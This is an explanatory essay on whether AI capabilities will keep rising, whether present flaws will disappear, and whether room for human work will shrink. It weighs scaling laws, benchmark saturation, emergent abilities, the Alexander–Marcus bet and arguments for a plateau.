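# Will AI overcome its present flaws, and will the room for human work shrink?

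## What is being predicted

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things people normally do with their minds, such as answering a question, writing a program or drawing a picture from a description. Since about 2022, most public discussion of AI has concerned language models, which produce text, and image models, which produce pictures. Many current systems handle both. They have improved quickly, but they have also become known for odd mistakes, such as invented facts, miscounted objects and garbled lettering on a shop sign. A common prediction, which people tend to state as a single thought, is that AI will keep getting better, so its mistakes will disappear, so there will be less and less left for people to do.

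That thought contains three claims. The first is that capabilities will keep rising, meaning that future systems will do things today's systems cannot. The second is that present flaws, the kinds of errors that current AI systems make often and competent people rarely make, will go away. The third is that niches for human work will shrink. A niche is a task or market in which people still earn money because AI does the job worse, costs more, is not allowed to do it, or is not what customers want. The two uses of "so" in the prediction need an argument, because any of these claims can be true while another is false.

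As of December 2026, AI has become more capable, but some flaws remain. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge found it working with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as the philosopher Dan Williams recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). As recently as February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, had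 listed mathematics problems that need novel insight among the things AI could not do. Yet current models still do badly at looking carefully at a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a new test built by Google researchers, includes a question about how many coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong. The test groups such questions into sets of near-identical ones and counts the sets that a model answers correctly every time. On the visual sets, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62%, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90%.

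AI can overcome a flaw and still leave room for human work, as it has in chess. Early chess programs blundered in ways no master would. The program Stockfish now plays better than any human ever has, as the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) points out in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*. Professional players still earn prize money and teaching fees, because the public wants to watch people play people. AI can also take over human work while its flaws remain. A firm may replace a worker with a system that makes more mistakes than the worker did, if the system is cheap and the mistakes cost little.

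Some official forecasts already treat the claims separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects investment to keep capabilities rising through 2030, but calls it substantially uncertain whether current shortcomings will be resolved. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* treats labour displacement as a separate uncertainty from the pace of technical advance, and leaves open whether AI will complement human labour or substitute for it.

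All three claims combine a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Williams finds the same combination in each part of a much stronger forecast, that AI will soon far exceed human ability at almost everything, and he thinks the best sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale. Someone can agree that AI errors are disappearing and still doubt that they will be gone by 2030, so a forecast without a date is very hard to prove wrong.

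### How developers make and improve the models

A model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers of simple calculating units. It acquires abilities such as recognizing a cat or completing a sentence from examples, not from rules that people write out. Developers have four main ways to improve it.

Developers first pretrain a model by running billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through it. With text, the model predicts the next word, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Many image generators are trained similarly, except that developers add random noise to a captioned picture and the model predicts what to remove. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The obvious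 way to improve the result is to do more pretraining. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reports that since 2010 the parameters of leading models have grown 2.4-fold a year, their training data 2.6-fold, and the computation used in training more than fourfold. The resulting improvements were regular enough for researchers to fit formulas to them, known as scaling laws. Better methods also halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

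Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects human ratings of the answers, and sometimes a program checks the answers automatically, which is easy for a sum or a piece of code and hard for a business plan. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model by setting an existing model many hard problems and training it to do more of whatever had led to right answers and less of whatever had led to wrong ones. Because this training depends on checking answers, Hobbs and colleagues expect the fastest progress where answers are easy to verify, as in mathematics. They also note that gains from this kind of training seem to carry over to other tasks less well than gains from pretraining.

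Developers can also let a finished model use more computation on each problem, called test-time compute, by having it generate intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered directly gave a sugar cube as its answer, while one that first worked through the clues considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly answered coffee bean. Extra steps reduce some flaws much more than others. When Kelly and colleagues raised the effort setting of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, the share of question sets it got right every time rose from 55% to 97.5% for mathematical and rule-following sets, but only from 67% to 70% for visual sets.

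The last method is to turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, a code editor and a memory store, and letting it act over many steps. An agent can write a program, run it, find that it calls a function that does not exist, and correct the mistake, so the model's errors need not end up in the finished work. But small errors also have more chances to make a project fail over a long chain of actions, with fewer points at which people can step in. Researchers therefore track an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person.

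### Benchmarks and saturation

Claims about rising capabilities mostly rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the maximum, and its scores can then no longer separate a good model from a better one. For instance, leading models score over 90% on MMLU, a widely used set of undergraduate-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law.

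A saturated benchmark is weaker evidence of mastery than it looks. The questions may have leaked into the training data, and they may cover only a narrow slice of the work the benchmark's name suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do well in controlled tests and worse under real conditions.

Researchers usually respond to saturation by building a harder test, and how they build it affects how to read the scores. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, tried every candidate question on leading models and threw out those that a model could answer. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) gives the first scores, from early 2025, as 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for OpenAI's o1. Live Science's *Acing this new AI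 exam* later put Google's Gemini 3 at 48.4%. Much of that rise must reflect real improvement, since the questions are hard by any standard. But the screening was designed to make the first scores low, and a model with different strengths from the ones used in the screening would have scored somewhat higher even if it were no better overall. The early scores therefore understated what models could do, and the later rise slightly overstates their progress.

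### Rarer is not the same as gone

*Humanity's First Exam*, the source of the coffee-mug question, by contrast tests things that most people find easy. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers to every question from each of 18 models. The five top-ranked models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, which is saturation by the usual measure. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each question in a family four times. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8%.

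Some of that fall follows from multiplying probabilities. If a model errs on 2.2% of answers, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, and its errors are random, the chance of sixteen right answers in a row is 0.978 to the power of 16, or about 70%. Astra reached 92.4% because its errors are not random. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right on all four, so it misses nearly the same few questions every time. Asking such a model again helps little. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always missed, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right.

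A flaw should count as gone when a model makes that kind of error no more often than a competent person does. Requiring zero errors would be too strict, because people make mistakes on these questions too. Human testers working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the leading models' score on a single try, though nobody tested the humans on the variants or asked them to repeat their answers. A model can beat people on the total and still have a flaw, because the two make different kinds of mistakes. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people were least accurate on calculation and logic and most accurate on pictures, while the models showed the opposite order. The exam can't be used to estimate how common such errors are in daily use, since its makers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly.

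The difference matters most where a single failure can do serious harm. Carlini worries about models that make things up so rarely that companies put them in charge of important decisions, and that then fail disastrously. When errors are frequent, people at least keep checking for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require.

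### Three meanings of "plateau"

People who doubt that AI capabilities will keep rising often predict a plateau. They may mean that gains will stop, that gains will slow, or that further gains will need a new kind of system.

The boldest of these forecasts is that AI progress will stop completely. Hobbs and colleagues included this among four scenarios for 2030 that they considered plausible on information up to October 2025. In their scenario, existing methods run into fundamental limits and nobody finds an innovation comparable to the transformer, the network design behind most current models. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with a stop at the level of 2025, but progress could still stop later. Even if progress stops, niches for human work could shrink, because firms in this scenario keep finding uses for the systems they already have.

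A milder prediction, based on older evidence, is that AI will improve more slowly. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, companies kept enlarging their models but saw smaller and smaller gains. They then turned to refining pretrained models, which improved performance on more specific tasks. If Newport is right, capabilities will still rise and flaws may still disappear, but later than enthusiasts expect and unevenly across tasks.

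EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* suggests that progress needs a new kind of system. It describes language models as a plateau, with several further breakthroughs still ahead. Carlini illustrates this argument with the problem of reaching the moon, where taller towers and hot-air balloons get closer but only a rocket gets there. He objects that physical laws explain why towers and balloons fail, whereas no known law sets a limit for language models. Critics, and Carlini himself, have named things that the models would never do, and the models have gone on to do them. He still suspects that some obstacle will turn up, but admits that he has no idea what it will be.

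This last meaning is the hardest to test because the two sides disagree about what counts as a new kind of system. Hobbs and colleagues call reinforcement learning for reasoning a notable departure from training models to predict the next word. Newport groups it with the techniques that refine an existing model. A critic who said in 2024 that gains from pretraining alone would fade can therefore cite the reasoning models as evidence of being right, and so can an optimist who said that language models would keep improving.

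## The case that present flaws will be overcome

In May 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to design a set of stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, a new image model from OpenAI, and described the results in Astral Codex Ten's *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design*. DALL-E 2 produced good pictures of Charles Darwin studying finches, but it struggled with requests that combined things that seldom appear together. When Alexander asked for the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a moose, the model included stained glass as an object in the picture instead of using it as the style. When he replaced the moose with a reindeer, the model dressed Brahe as Santa Claus. Alexander concluded that every object in a scene influenced everything else in it. Even so, he declined to call these problems inherent to AI art. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of them, and he expected them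 to go away within a few months of research.

A reader called Vitor disagreed, arguing that DALL-E 2 could not work out what a request meant because that takes an internal model of the world, and that a true solution would be about as hard as building general intelligence. Alexander doubts that understanding is separate from pattern-matching. He argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that models move from matching shallow patterns to deeper ones, and that people call it understanding once the patterns are as deep as those that humans match. The two made a bet and Alexander won, though it took three years rather than a few months.

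Until about 2021, Carlini regarded language models as fun toys with no practical use. He thought that training a model to predict the next word could not give it an internal model of the world, so its answers would lose coherence after a few paragraphs, but later models wrote coherently at length.

When Carlini looked for a new limit on AI, he found that most of the candidates had already begun to fail. Language models trained on chess games between weak players had played better than anyone in those games, although some people held that a model can't outperform the examples it learns from. Reasoning models can solve problems that need many steps, which others had thought impossible because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces. These models write out their working, so the calculation grows with the length of the working. In March 2025, Carlini thought the last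 barrier that might hold was the production of new knowledge, although he found it hard to define. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026.

Carlini's forecast was therefore very wide. He would not be surprised if models outperformed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways.

### Four sources of progress

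The writer Benjamin Todd gives a reason to expect the improvement to continue in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he wrote in March 2025 for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours and updated in October 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that does almost all mental tasks better than people.) Todd attributes recent progress to four drivers, which are the methods described earlier: pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and building agents. In 2025 he expected all four to keep working until at least 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he says they have kept working so far.

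Growth in pretraining has slowed, which Todd thinks is because developers have found even better uses for their computation. He points to Anthropic's Mythos, which scored well ahead of the trend, probably because of a larger pretraining run. Reinforcement learning brought especially fast gains. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and others can't, even with half an hour of searching the web. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on it in 2023. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to turn a later model, GPT-4o, into o1, which scored 70% in 2024.

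Test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a problem, has grown enormously. In September 2026 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, generating more than 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Todd equates this to over a thousand years of human thought. Agents can also complete longer tasks. At a 50% success rate, GPT-4 managed tasks that take a person a few minutes, while the best models of September 2026 managed tasks that take a person more than 16 hours. At an 80% success rate, those newer models managed only tasks of about three hours.

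Todd argues that AI can keep improving even if one driver of progress fades, because another will replace it. When pretraining seemed to falter in 2024, reasoning models took over, and he thinks this will happen again because researchers notice when returns diminish and look for something else. He expects at least one new driver by 2030, as long as computing power and research talent keep growing, but he also expects that growth to run into bottlenecks from about 2028. Carlini raises a different doubt, that reinforcement learning may have been a one-off trick, or that each new trick will be harder to find than the last. The field has made too few such switches to rule this out.

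### How a smooth fall in error becomes a new skill

Training reduces a model's errors gradually, whereas flaws often seem to vanish all at once. To see how both can be true, it helps to start with the measure of error used in pretraining. For each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this scaling law to the results:

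L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the model's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because even a perfect predictor can't know which of several sensible words a writer will choose. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b from the experiments. A and B set how large the two extra terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

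Because the terms are added together, enlarging the model alone doesn't shrink the data term. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that early large models such as GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had only one or two tokens of training data per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to build Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and about 20 tokens for each. It performed better than Gopher, a model four times its size that took the same amount of computation to train.

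The first published constants were somewhat wrong, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.35, B = 2,085 and b = 0.37. With these values, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, of which 0.16 is removable. A model with a tenth of the parameters and data would have a removable loss of 0.36, and one with ten times as much of both would have 0.07. Each tenfold increase in parameters and data multiplies the computation by about a hundred and cuts the removable loss by a little more than half.

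The formula is only a pattern in data, and it becomes less reliable the further anyone extends it. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted it to the smaller training runs in the same data and used it to predict larger ones, which took up to 50 times as much computation as any run in the fit. Its predictions were much less accurate than its fit to the full data, and they got worse as the gap in computation widened. The formula also covers only the average error in pretraining, so it can't show which particular mistakes will disappear.

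A small fall in average error can produce a large jump in a skill. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%, while the loss, or average error, fell steadily.

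Part of the explanation is that a sum counts as right only if every digit is right. Suppose for simplicity that each answer has three digits and that the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The middle model was already much better at digits than the smallest one, but its score on whole sums was only 7 percentage points higher.

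The same reasoning applies to any task with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct its mistakes, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the longest task such a model can finish with probability s is therefore ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99%, and about 690 at 99.9%. On a benchmark of single steps, the rise from 99% to 99.9% would look as if progress had stalled, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. Todd gives the example of booking a hotel, which he treats as about 20 steps. A model succeeds 12% of the time if it is 90% accurate per step, and 82% of the time if it is 99% accurate.

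This can't explain every jump. The survey lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, where scores rose sharply even on measures that give partial credit. Sudden jumps also make forecasting harder for both critics and optimists. A skill that models lack today may not be far off, and the loss doesn't show when it will arrive.

### Why low scores mislead

Todd says some of his own forecasts were too cautious because of a related mistake, which was to judge gains on low benchmark scores by percentage points. A better measure for this purpose is the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of correct answers. The log-odds rise by 0.71 when a score goes from 2% to 4% (from −3.89 to −3.18), by 0.81 when it goes from 10% to 20%, and by only 0.20 when it goes from 10% to 12%. Doubling a very low score is therefore much more like doubling a score of 10%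 than like adding two points to it.

Log-odds suit benchmarks whose questions vary in difficulty. As a model improves steadily, it first solves a few easy questions, then many middling ones, and finally the few hardest, so its score follows an S-shaped curve. If the curve has the common logistic shape, the log-odds rise in a straight line. A model that started at 2% and gained about 0.71 in log-odds each year would score 4%, 8%, 15%, 26%, 42% and 60% over the next six years. Someone who saw only the 2% and 4% scores and assumed a gain of two points a year would expect the model to take 23 more years to reach 50%, but on the log-odds line it would take less than five.

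Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, rose even faster. The best model solved 2% of the problems when Epoch launched the benchmark in late 2024. Todd gives the top score as 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. In log-odds, the top score rose by 3.5 in the first period of a little over a year and by 3.2 in the next nine months.

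Log-odds can mislead too. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a rise from 2% to 4% is two more right answers, which could be luck. Extending the straight line also means assuming that the remaining questions are just harder versions of the ones a model already solves. If some of them need an ability that training doesn't provide, the score will level off below 100%, however steadily it rose before.

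### From past flaws to present ones

Nothing so far shows that any particular flaw will go away. To argue that one will, optimists tend to point out that many others already have. Alexander makes this inference openly in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. He describes a cycle in which a critic shows that a new model fails at trivial tasks and concludes that they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly less trivial ones.

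People may remember the flaws that developers fixed and forget the rest, because a fixed flaw makes a good story and users learn to work around one that stays. The best way to correct for this is to test newer models on a list of flaws that someone wrote before knowing which would be fixed. Alexander did this with lists by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. In January 2020 Marcus had published prompts that GPT-2 completed absurdly. For example, it gave five as the total when one trophy was added to two on a table. Alexander tried nine of these prompts on a 2022 version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He then tried six prompts from a later article that Marcus co-wrote about the original GPT-3, and gave the 2022 version 4.5 out of 6.

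The combined figure is between 63% and 77%, on items a critic had picked to show the models at their worst. But there were only 15 prompts, Alexander marked the answers himself, and he used most, but not all, of Marcus's examples. The older models might also have got a few right on a second try.

In a larger test, Hoffmann and colleagues ran Chinchilla on the same 62 BIG-bench tasks that an earlier paper had used for Gopher. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of them, and average accuracy rose from 54.4% to 65.1%. The improvement was very broad, but Chinchilla was still wrong about a third of the time.

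In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that the image prompts in Alexander's bet now work, but denies that this shows much. He says companies may have trained their models on the prompts, which have circulated in public for years. (Alexander had tried to guard against this in his GPT-3 test by adding a similar new prompt for each old one.) More importantly, a model can succeed on particular examples without mastering the ability behind them. The ability at issue was compositionality, the ability to build or understand a whole from its parts and their relations. Marcus found half a dozen new failures of compositionality in less than an hour, in the model that had won Alexander the bet.

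Alexander partly agrees. He says nothing in his tests proves Marcus wrong, since developers could also fix one complaint after another about ELIZA, a primitive chatbot from the 1960s, without making it intelligent. He also found a request that the winning model could not get quite right, for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a set headline and a raven holding a key. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once. If the comparison is right, the requests that make models fail should become more and more elaborate until people fail at them too, at which point the flaw will be gone. If Marcus is right, fairly simple requests will keep exposing it.

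The record is a better guide when people know what causes a flaw and which kind of training or computation affects it. Sinha and colleagues studied one such case by giving models a list of words, each with a number, and having them keep a running total as new words came in. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns even the best was getting the total right less than half the time. The researchers then inserted errors into the models' earlier answers, and the more errors they inserted, the more new ones the models made.

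Training the models to reason before answering fixed this flaw, though making them larger had not. In a version of the task with many steps in a single turn, DeepSeek's V3 failed within four steps, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

Plausible explanations of why a flaw must be permanent have also turned out to be wrong. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so no model trained on text would ever learn this. Todd reports that within months GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this with some consistency, and that GPT-4 answered it easily.

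The argument is weakest for flaws that none of the four drivers clearly reduces. Todd thinks the strongest objection to his view concerns long, loosely defined tasks that depend on a lot of context. The training data lacks examples of these tasks, and nobody can check the results quickly, so reinforcement learning has little to reward. He replies that reasoning skills carry over to such tasks "at least a bit", and that AI can help grade the answers. Errors in perceiving images are another hard case, since extra reasoning did little to reduce them in *Humanity's First Exam*. Todd suggests that pretraining on more images and video might help.

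Carlini proposes a fairer test than arguing over old examples. A sceptic would write down a set of tasks that people find trivial but that the sceptic expects no model to solve in the near future, and both sides would wait a year or two. He gives the models about a 70% chance of winning. Marcus predicts that failures of compositionality will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

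## The case that current systems will level off

Most people who expect AI to level off agree that it has improved quickly, but they doubt that the speed of the improvement shows how far it will go. *Will AI just keep getting better?*, an essay from No More Marking, an organisation that assesses pupils' writing, gives a comparison that sceptics often use, in which someone plants a tree to reach the moon. The tree grows quickly, and the planter extends the line of its growth to predict the day it will arrive. But no tree can grow that tall, so the forecast fails, however well it fitted the early years.

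Language models are like the tree only if three things are true. First, something about how they work must limit what they can do, as the difficulty of lifting water limits a tree's height. Second, that limit must be too low for them to reach AGI, though it may still leave room for a great deal of progress. Third, developers must keep relying on the same method. If they can add another when progress slows, as they did with reinforcement learning, a limit on the old method need not limit the systems people use.

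Fast early growth can't show whether such a limit exists, because a tree and a rocket both gain height at first. No More Marking draws warnings from fusion power, which researchers have pursued for most of a century without producing energy at scale, and from air travel, whose speed rose quickly and then stopped rising. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers 11 measures of performance, with 23 periods of progress and 18 plateaus. The periods of progress lasted from 5 to 78 years, averaging 20, while developers have been scaling up language models for only about nine. Its compilers were looking for examples of progress stopping and picked out the plateaus by eye, so the list is no basis for estimating how likely AI is to level off.

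The case for a plateau therefore depends on particular reasons to expect a limit. Sceptics point to the design of the models, the resources that go into them, the need for checkable answers, and their inability to learn on the job.

### The design of the models

Gary Marcus, who disputed the meaning of Alexander's bet, thinks language models are limited by their design because they lack stable representations of the things they deal with. A person who hears that a cup is now in the kitchen keeps a record of where it is and uses that record to answer later questions about the cup. In his view, a language model has only a vast set of statistical associations, which usually give the right answer but may give a different one when the wording changes. He thinks more data and parameters enrich these associations but don't turn them into a record.

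Scaling laws don't resolve this objection, because they describe how well a model predicts words. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) repeats his 2022 warning that predicting words is not the same as comprehension. He adds that the laws are only observations, like Moore's law in computer chips, which held for decades and then arguably slowed. He cites Elon Musk's Grok 3, which used 15 times the computation of Grok 2. It gave Marcus a confident account of a large earthquake in Montana that had not happened, and it could not label the basic parts of a bicycle.

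Two mistakes show that a kind of error still occurs, but not whether it has become rarer. If all the extra computation had gone into pretraining, the Chinchilla formula would put Grok 3's removable loss nearly 40% below Grok 2's, but a model with that improvement could still invent earthquakes.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) makes fun of a more sweeping version of the argument. "Stochastic parrot" is a 2021 label for a system that strings together likely words without understanding them. The proof is hard to reconcile with that description, because the checking programs would have rejected it for a single invalid step in its 17 million lines.

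Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Claude did not produce it alone. Alpöge guided the work for months, and the proof also relied on Lean, which Marcus describes as symbolic AI, meaning it follows explicit rules instead of learned associations. If he is right, a language model by itself may well have the weakness he describes, but developers can get around it by connecting the model to a tool that does not share it, at least in fields where such a tool exists.

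### Data, money, chips and power

Models might also level off because developers run short of training data. The computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor explained in *Is AI progress slowing down?* in December 2024 that GPT-4 and its rivals had already used most of the data that developers could easily get. They did not conclude that data had run out. Google, for example, might train a model on YouTube videos and not just their transcripts, but outsiders could not tell whether that would help or whether anyone had tried it.

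Extra computation costs money and brings diminishing returns. By the Chinchilla formula, developers need about a hundred times the computation to cut the removable loss by a little more than half. That would take a little over three years if computation grows fourfold a year, roughly its recent rate, but more than eleven if growth fell to 1.5-fold a year. The technology writer Ramez Naam also argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, though he still expects very rapid progress.

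Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, thinks funding for AI may soon run out. He cites a report that Anthropic spent $10 billion developing its Claude 5.5 models. He says rival companies use similar techniques and data, so none of them can keep a lead, and they cut prices and struggle to make a profit. The chipmaker Nvidia had been financing many companies that depend on its chips, and Marcus expects it to become more cautious. In the six months to November 13, 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 29% and those of CoreWeave, a computing company, fell 54%. Three days later, in *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) judged that the bubble had probably popped.

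Marcus has been warning about the finances since August 2023, and he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. AI companies' share prices are also a poor guide to what the models can do. A crash would affect capabilities mainly by cutting the budget for the next round of training.

Even with enough money, chips and electricity could run short, because factories and power stations take years to build. But a shortage of any of these inputs would probably slow progress before stopping it. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods had halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. If that rate continued while computation stayed fixed, developers would get the effect of a hundredfold increase in computation in about four and a half years. That projection is generous, since researchers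 find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips. Narayanan and colleagues also cite an August 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, which found that scaling could continue until 2030.

### The need for checkable answers

Reinforcement learning also has a limit, because it needs some way to tell good attempts from bad ones. In early 2025 Marcus noticed that companies with reasoning models were all showing off results in mathematics and coding. He thought this was probably because developers can generate huge amounts of verified data in those subjects, and he doubted that the method would work well on open-ended problems.

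Early results fitted this explanation. Narayanan and colleagues collected comparisons of OpenAI's o1 with ordinary language models such as GPT-4o. o1 made large gains on exams in mathematics and physics and on the law school admission test, smaller gains in biology and econometrics, and almost none in English. Some failures also come from missing knowledge, which extra reasoning can't supply. A model whose training data lacked the idioms of a little-used language can't work them out by reasoning for longer.

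An imperfect checker also limits accuracy when a model keeps trying until an answer passes. Suppose the model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, and the checker passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are right and pass, while 45 are wrong and pass. The first answer to pass is therefore right only 69% of the time, however many attempts are allowed. On a harder problem that the model solves on 1% of attempts, it is right only 17% of the time. Narayanan and colleagues found that with a slightly imperfect checker, performance in many realistic coding settings peaked after about 10 attempts and then declined.

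They also recall that reinforcement learning had produced breakthroughs in Atari games about a decade before. Many researchers hoped it would lead to AGI, but the techniques did not spread beyond narrow domains.

Marcus interprets the Riemann proof in much the same way. Alpöge and Claude could draw on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people, or more, had built over years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing like it. Marcus compares the proof to the computer Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had already made the same comparison about the Navier–Stokes result, according to Scientific American, but he meant that a turning point had come. Marcus's version has a weakness, because Deep Blue could only play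 chess, whereas people also use Claude to write programs and draft letters.

Others expect the methods behind the proof to spread much further. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. He and Marcus agree that testing matters but disagree about how much important work can be tested.

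Experimental science is a middle case. In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (2026), the neuroscientist who blogs as Neuroskeptic asks what the proof means for people who work with experiments and data. An experiment does test an idea, but it may take months, so a model can't learn from millions of experiments as it can from millions of attempted proofs.

### Learning on the job

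New employees usually improve over their first months as they learn how the firm works, which clients are difficult and which mistakes to avoid. A language model normally does not, because its weights stay fixed after training. It can use information from the current conversation, but it loses that information when the conversation ends unless another system saves it. A model could therefore match a good worker on an hour-long test and still fall behind over a year.

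This worry appears in a 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to The Decoder, the report lists continuous learning and long-term planning among the skills that current systems still struggle with. In its chapter on robots and other systems with bodies, AAAI (2025) argues that an agent can't learn how to act from text or video alone, because the common sense it needs comes from interaction. This is an objection to a training method, which developers can change, and in the same chapter AAAI finds no intrinsic obstacle so far to building such agents with human-level performance.

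Partial remedies already exist. An agent can keep notes in a memory store and read them before each task, although the notes may not capture everything it could learn from practice. Developers can also collect records of work and train the next version on them. Narayanan and colleagues mention a suspicion that OpenAI offered customers a fine-tuning service partly to gather such data from many fields. A model that learned this way would improve only with each new version, but every copy would benefit from the other copies' experience.

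Ordinary benchmarks usually start each task from scratch, so they can't measure whether these remedies work as well as practice does. A better test would track an agent through several months in one job and count its mistakes at the beginning and the end.

### The plateau claims of 2024 and 2025

The idea that AI was levelling off became news in November 2024, when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. OpenAI insiders said that Orion, the planned replacement for GPT-4, was not reliably better. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, took the reports as mounting evidence that explosive growth might be ending. Marcus told Time, "Now it seems like we are stuck." Even Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, said that the age of scaling had given way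 to one of "wonder and discovery".

Narayanan and colleagues were more cautious and thought it premature to declare the end of model scaling, because a disappointing training run might have technical causes that a company could fix. They pointed out that Sutskever now ran a start-up with much less money than its rivals, which gave him a reason to play down the value of size. They expected test-time compute to bring rapid short-term gains that would be uneven and hard to predict.

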